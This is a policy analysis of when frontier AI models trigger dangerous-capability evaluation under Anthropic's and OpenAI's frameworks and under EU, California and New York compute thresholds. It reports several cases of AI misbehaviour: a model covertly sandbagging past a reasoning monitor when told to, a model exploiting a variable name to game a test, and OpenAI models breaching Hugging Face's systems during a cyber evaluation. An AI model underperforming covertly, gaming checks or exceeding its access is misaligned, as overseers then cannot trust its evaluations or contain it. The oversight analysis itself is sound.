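By early 2026 Anthropic was running out of ways to show that a model fell short in AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of internal research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher at scores below 0.6, a cutoff based on the task designer's judgement. Most of Anthropic's other autonomy tests were saturated. In February it acknowledged that ruling out the lower threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

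Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The staff found that it could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities.

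METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how fragile this evidence was. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, but five people initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic did not follow up in this way with staff whose first answers implied low risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

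### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy that same month. It removed the fourfold and six-month triggers and now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever their scores. A model with a misleadingly low score is therefore less likely to be overlooked. But Anthropic no longer has a numerical rule for when a new model needs another round of tests.

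The nearest equivalent is an analysis that Anthropic must publish outside the regular cycle whenever it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (harmful behaviour its developers did not intend) or automated research. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", as it did for the 2025 phrase "notably more capable". It also does not commit to new domain tests for the analysis, which may consist of an explanation of how the new model changes earlier conclusions.

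Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whether or not its competitors did the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

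This explains why a company might loosen its commitment to pause, but not why it would drop a rule about when to test. Knowing what one's own model can do is just as useful when a rival is careless. Anthropic gives a more practical reason for that change. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It made a related point in 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance because preset tests might miss emerging risks and its best tests changed too often. The experience with Opus 4.6 supports this argument, although it is stronger evidence against fixed pass marks than against a fixed schedule.

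In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but regrets the loss of what he calls "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance how it will respond to a given event. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks rules should be much harder to relax when a model is about to break them, which is when the temptation to relax them is greatest. This leaves open whether a history of discarded triggers makes a screen a formality.

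### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a capability threshold for "automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now, it evaluates only AI research. Anthropic says it chose this field because it suits the current strengths of AI systems, is easier to assess than the others, and could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly if AI progress sped up.

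Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

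Twice the rate means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because progress multiplies, a year at twice the rate would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9). The new policy thus still uses effective compute, but to measure the company's pace instead of the distance between two models.

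### From AI research to weapons research

AI research can stand in for weapons research only if models become able to automate it no later than the other key domains. Anthropic expects that they will. This is a reasonable expectation because AI experiments run on computers and often produce a score within hours, while a new weapon or reactor needs physical testing. METR thinks the claim is likely to be correct but notes that Anthropic gave no argument for it. METR suggests checking it by comparing models' performance with that of experts in several dangerous fields, or by asking experts who have tried to automate their own work.

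The order may not always hold. Anthropic tests directly for help with biological weapons, and in 2025 it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave serious help with known ones. At that point it had not yet concluded that any model could automate even an entry-level AI researcher's job. Helping a novice is a lower bar than automating a research team, so the comparison is not quite fair. But a weapons programme may only need help with the one step at which its engineers are stuck. A September 2026 report on misuse (Anthropic, 2026) lists conventional weapons development among the activities Anthropic had disrupted. Apart from one unrelated case, all of these activities involved models less capable than Anthropic's best. The report shows that people try to use such models for weapons, but not that the models sped up their work.

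The inference also requires evaluators to recognise automated AI research. Suppose they tested for it by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. Once newer models had learned of the human method, evaluators would have to base the test on another discovery. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because a model that is bad at inventing new methods may still save researchers a great deal of time on programming and running experiments.

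Evidence from inside a company can capture this kind of help. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment in autumn 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But a company's overall pace does not show which research tasks the models can do, and that information is needed to judge whether AI could speed up weapons research.

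Even measures of a single model can diverge. Anthropic's August report discusses Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, however, it led by only 1.5 points, which he equates to about a month of progress.

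Outside evaluators have had to base their judgements on a combination of such indicators. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. AI research may still be easier to assess than weapons research, as Anthropic maintains, even if both are hard to assess.

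Even a perfect measurement would help only if models below the threshold were too weak to be dangerous in other fields. In February Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the risk from automated research in any domain was low. METR objected that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's current definition partly answers this objection, because a doubling in the pace of progress counts even if people remain involved.

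The same definition could also miss models that are useful for weapons research. In July Anthropic specified that it would not consider the threshold met if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing for other reasons. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, since a steady trend gives little reason to expect it. It makes less sense when the threshold is a stand-in for weapons research ability, because models that do most of a company's research could presumably do a lot for a weapons laboratory too, whether or not the company's own progress is speeding up.

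Finally, the warning has to come early enough to be useful. Anthropic argues that accelerating AI research could bring on the other threats very quickly. That is a good reason to watch AI research closely, and also to have tests for energy, robotics and weapons ready beforehand, because there may be little time to develop them afterwards. Anthropic's plans for the threshold do not include such tests.

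### What crossing the threshold starts

At this threshold, Anthropic itself intends to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that could probably keep out the best-resourced attackers.

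The follow-up assessment is an external review of the risk report. Anthropic guarantees one only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if outsiders who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, can decide that a report meets this description. The Trust can also request a review in other cases.

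The second condition makes some sense, because anyone can examine a report that contains all the important evidence. But someone who can read the report may not have the time or expertise to check it. A reviewer chosen under the policy must have experience evaluating dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and receives a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on the redactions and the quality of the reasoning and evidence. The reviewer does not have to run new tests, so if Anthropic left weapons research out of its analysis, the reviewer could object to the gap, as METR did when it reviewed the February report, but would not have to fill it.

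METR reviewed the sections on automated research in the February and August reports, even though Anthropic had not determined at the time that any model had crossed the threshold that triggers a review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

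The disagreement was over a very small margin. Anthropic had written publicly that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. With a plausible range as wide as METR's later estimate of 1.3 to 3, nobody could reliably tell 1.97 from 2. Readers can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

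### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. As Zinner recounts, it made the announcement in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, and based the determination on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on how its existing models performed. The day before, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

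The two statements are compatible because acceleration describes the company's progress, not any one model. Relying on expectations also has an advantage, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

But the external review rule applies to models. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, then on a literal reading a report has no "highly capable" model to cover, and the guarantee does not yet apply. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

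The announcement is some evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction that developers will change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had narrowed the definition in July, a week before the cut-off date for its August report, but in November it declared the threshold met before its current models required it to. The declaration placed little burden on the company, though, because meeting this threshold does not by itself oblige it to restrict anything. Anthropic has separately committed to delaying development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

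At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allows the company to do this at any time, even without a trigger.

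## OpenAI's framework: automated tests in named domains, then expert study

OpenAI also tests its models in two stages, but its first stage already tests for particular dangers instead of using a general science score to choose which models to examine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing kind of severe harm considerably more likely, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A model that reaches Critical could make a new kind of harm possible, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model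 before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

### Automated tests close to the danger

OpenAI runs automated tests, called scalable evaluations, on every model in scope to measure proxies for the dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

In biology, OpenAI usually bases these scores on how specialists perform. For one set of open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it tested 19 scientists with PhDs and used the 80th-percentile score, 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety testing of a model released in September, gives these results for the High threshold:

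| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded the one for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided about 16, ten of which it needed to reach the threshold. OpenAI's rule is safer than Microsoft's, which classes models that do not respond as low risk. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold are saturated, and is considering retiring them. That would leave one test on which Astra exceeded the threshold and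 one on which it did not.

Thresholds for Critical capability are harder to set. In one test, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through receptors from various mammals, and evaluators compare its answers with unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI chose a provisional threshold of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.45 at best and also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI is retiring an older test partly because some early versions of the model inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

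OpenAI can also use a model's results on the High tests to decide whether to run the Critical ones. It did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This is a two-stage screen within a single domain, and it depends on how well evaluators drew out Luna's abilities on the easier tests.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more general problem for automated tests. When researchers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform covertly when told to, but not that it underperformed in the real tests. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

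### When a deep dive happens

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which has three main options. It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or decide that it has not and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include adversarial testing by experts, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

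A deep dive is therefore not mandatory when a model scores above an indicative threshold. Even when automated tests suggest that a model may have Critical capability, the group "retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations". OpenAI promises outside testing only if it decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

Skipping the deep dive can be the cautious choice. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology based on the automated tests and earlier work, and left open that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In the earlier example of 40 models, skipping the follow-up would put safeguards on more of the dangerous models, but also on ten times as many harmless ones. The risk is that the group could also doubt a worrying result and dismiss it without an expert study. The framework, which calls for "holistic judgment", does not rule this out.

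The current wording is slightly firmer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's policy, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It supplements the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI no longer uses the term "deep dive" in this document, but says that it considers expert testing, consultations and outside evaluations when it assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. It still does not specify when it will commission them. OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot show that a model has one, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

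### Why a threat nobody can describe does not qualify

An ability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
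- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Suppose evaluators suspect that a model with exceptional ability in chemistry could help create some new weapon, but they cannot say what kind. Even if the suspicion is reasonable, the risk is not "plausible" in OpenAI's sense, because nobody can identify the pathway. It is also not measurable, because without a description of the weapon, nobody can check how closely the skill measured by a chemistry benchmark tracks the ability to make it.

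Such criteria make sense because, without a pathway, evaluators do not know what to test and engineers do not know which requests to block. OpenAI also reviews its categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. But no test result requires it to search for a new domain, so the framework covers a threat only if someone has described it by other means.

AI self-improvement is a partial exception, because OpenAI names the process without specifying the dangers it might lead to. The company worries that progress could become so fast that new risks emerge before it can identify them. One could argue for tracking general scientific research on the same grounds. But OpenAI does not use self-improvement as a trigger for tests in other domains. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security, and at the Critical threshold, it requires a halt to development until it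 has specified adequate safeguards. Astra did not reach High. It scored 78%, below the indicative threshold, on a test based on 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

### Could general research ability be a Research Category?

OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that do not meet the five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. The list consists of long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these abilities, improving ways of measuring them, and publishing summaries where feasible. It does not have to set capability thresholds first.

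General research ability would fit OpenAI's description of its Research Categories. Some of these "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", and so does the link between scientific skill and unknown weapons. Listing general research ability would give OpenAI a reason to pay people to look for ways one could lead to the other. It would not create a two-stage screen, though, because OpenAI would not have to start this work when a model reached a certain score, or hold the model back until the results were in.

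OpenAI could add a rule requiring expert consultation whenever a model reached a certain science score. It already has a similar rule for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category must have a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour, even though OpenAI is still working out how to measure autonomy.

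A Research Category can also remain one indefinitely. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this list in 2025, saying that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

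### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement did not name the tests or the experts, or give any scores.

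A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either, but it imposed restrictions immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold eleven days later.

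It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from this finding. Shortly before, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

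On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The system card gives no indicative thresholds for the cyber tests, so the decision seems to have relied more on judgement than on preset scores.

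In the expert study, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, then supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

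Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's specialists described success against two, so there was doubt about whether Astra met it. OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion. OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities, but Irregular is the only outside evaluator it names in the cyber assessment.

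OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released it on 3 September, still rated Critical. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access to verified defenders later. In tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working attack demonstrations with its standard safeguards and 92% with the safeguards set for verified defenders.

This episode shows the main advantage of naming domains in advance. OpenAI had already written a threshold for cyberattacks, so its staff knew what an alarming result would look like and could impose restrictions within a day of reaching their conclusion. The content of those restrictions was less settled. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Zach Stein-Perlman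 had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI ended up continuing some of Astra's development under stricter controls while it worked out the rest of its response.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

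## European and US law: training compute as the trigger

OpenAI can decide how to interpret its own test results, and Anthropic can rewrite a trigger that no longer suits it. But a legislature needs a trigger that works the same way for every developer, and so far legislatures have chosen training compute. This is the broadest proxy, because it measures the amount of computation used to train a model rather than any of the model's abilities.

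In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers planning a model above it had to notify the government and share their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the same threshold. The EU AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. About a thousand of these chips would need a year to reach 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of this size would cost $7 million at 2024 prices, and one with 10^26 operations would cost $70 million.

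### The European presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these would be hard to establish for every new model, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can come before the model exists.

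Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A model above the compute threshold can still be put on the market, but the security duty applies whatever the evaluation finds, much like Microsoft's baseline protection.

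A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The developer can later ask for a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the Commission designated the model.

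The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so providers should find it easier to rebut the presumption for any given model as the field advances. Like Microsoft's 2025 trigger, this standard could exempt a dangerous model just because others have overtaken it.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Compute therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to argue for an exemption once a model exceeds 10^25 operations. Someone else has to notice a risky model below that threshold, as with the exceptions that the Frontier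 Model Forum allows.

### When lighter evaluation is enough

The details of the evaluation are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also has a process for identifying others. Signatories run demanding evaluations for each risk before release and normally bring in independent evaluators. During development they can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they set themselves.

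A signatory does not need the independent evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is normally a model that has been through the full process and whose risk the signatory found acceptable. The signatory must know the reference model well, which is easiest if it built the model itself. The new model then has to satisfy these conditions:

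- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

In effect, the Code adds a second screen for models that the compute threshold has already flagged. This is sensible because a threshold of 10^25 flags many models that differ little from their predecessors, and independent evaluators are scarce. Low scores alone do not satisfy the rule. A small model that matches its reference on every biology benchmark but can now operate laboratory software would fail the first or the last condition, if someone at the company recognized why that new ability mattered.

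The main danger, as in any comparison with an older model, is that evaluators underestimated the reference model. The margin is a smaller worry, although a company that kept replacing its reference with its newest model could accumulate a large increase through steps that each look insignificant. Anthropic's old fourfold rule prevented this by counting from the last fully tested model.

### California and New York

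California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

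Most assessment duties fall on this last group. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents, but they don't need a framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore build the most capable model in the world without a statutory duty to assess it.

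SB 53 lets the company choose its tests but defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of three things, however high the model scores in science: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades human control.

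New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue figures. But developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

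Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains why California's SB 53 requires so few specific tests. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law is meant to produce evidence for later legislation. Its scope therefore also matters because the state will learn about the wrong models if the most informative ones fall below the compute threshold.

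### The argument for counting operations

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They start from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these links is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". If compute, prediction, capability and risk formed a simple chain, with a correlation of 0.8 at each of the three links, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8³).

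Compute makes up for this because a developer can calculate it before training starts, at almost no cost, from the model's design and the amount of data. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions while the model is still being built, which no capability test allows. A company could lower a model's benchmark score without making the model less useful, but for a given design and training method it can't cut compute without making the model worse. Cloud providers could check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

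Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be. They think compute should trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine the safeguards. They would allow a few precautions to depend on compute alone, as long as a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society.

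### Algorithms, reasoning and distillation

The threshold is a number of training operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a level of ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, below even the European threshold.

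Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate, but the law would then apply to many of the small firms it was supposed to spare. To follow the same level of ability for two years, the threshold would have to fall ninefold. Hardware also gets cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. Together, these changes would cut the cost of a training run at the threshold about eighteenfold, from $70 million to around $4 million. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise thresholds as well as to lower them, and suggest adding other measures as compute becomes less informative.

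Reasoning at run time is harder for a training-compute threshold to account for. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute for each answer, but none of this counts as training, so a model can become more capable after release if users let it think for longer. Heim and Koessler report estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

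They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much. That advice is now outdated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's data that its pre-training improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. California's threshold includes compute used for reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the AI Act includes all computation meant to enhance a model before release, but neither can include compute used to run the model after release.

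In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little to the small model's total. A large model with 200 billion active parameters needs roughly 4 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens of text, which is 4% of the European threshold. Training the large model took far more. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with distillation directly. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, so coverage depended on the source of the model's ability instead of its size.

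### A leading model below the line

By the end of 2026 these objections applied to real models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training, so California's broader way of counting would not bring these models into scope either.

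Kaplan did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line and that Anthropic's largest models were above it. If so, Opus 4.6 was below the line even though it was good enough at AI research that Anthropic had trouble ruling out that the model had reached its lower threshold for automation.

The laws would treat such models very differently:

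| Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^24 | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |

In California, then, Anthropic could release a model of the middle kind without publishing the risk assessment that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. The company would remain in scope if it had trained any model above 10^26, as Nesov assumes. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, which can also cover smaller models. Anthropic has chosen to cover all its publicly deployed models in its scaling policy. But a competitor that had never trained a model above 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, even if its model were the best in the world. California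 can fix this only by changing the law. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, but the review only produces recommendations to the legislature.

European law compares well, partly by luck. Critics said its compute threshold was too low, and that low threshold now keeps the law relevant, though perhaps not for long. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft says matches Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark, may already fall just below the threshold. For such models, Europe depends on developers coming forward or on the Commission's power to designate them.

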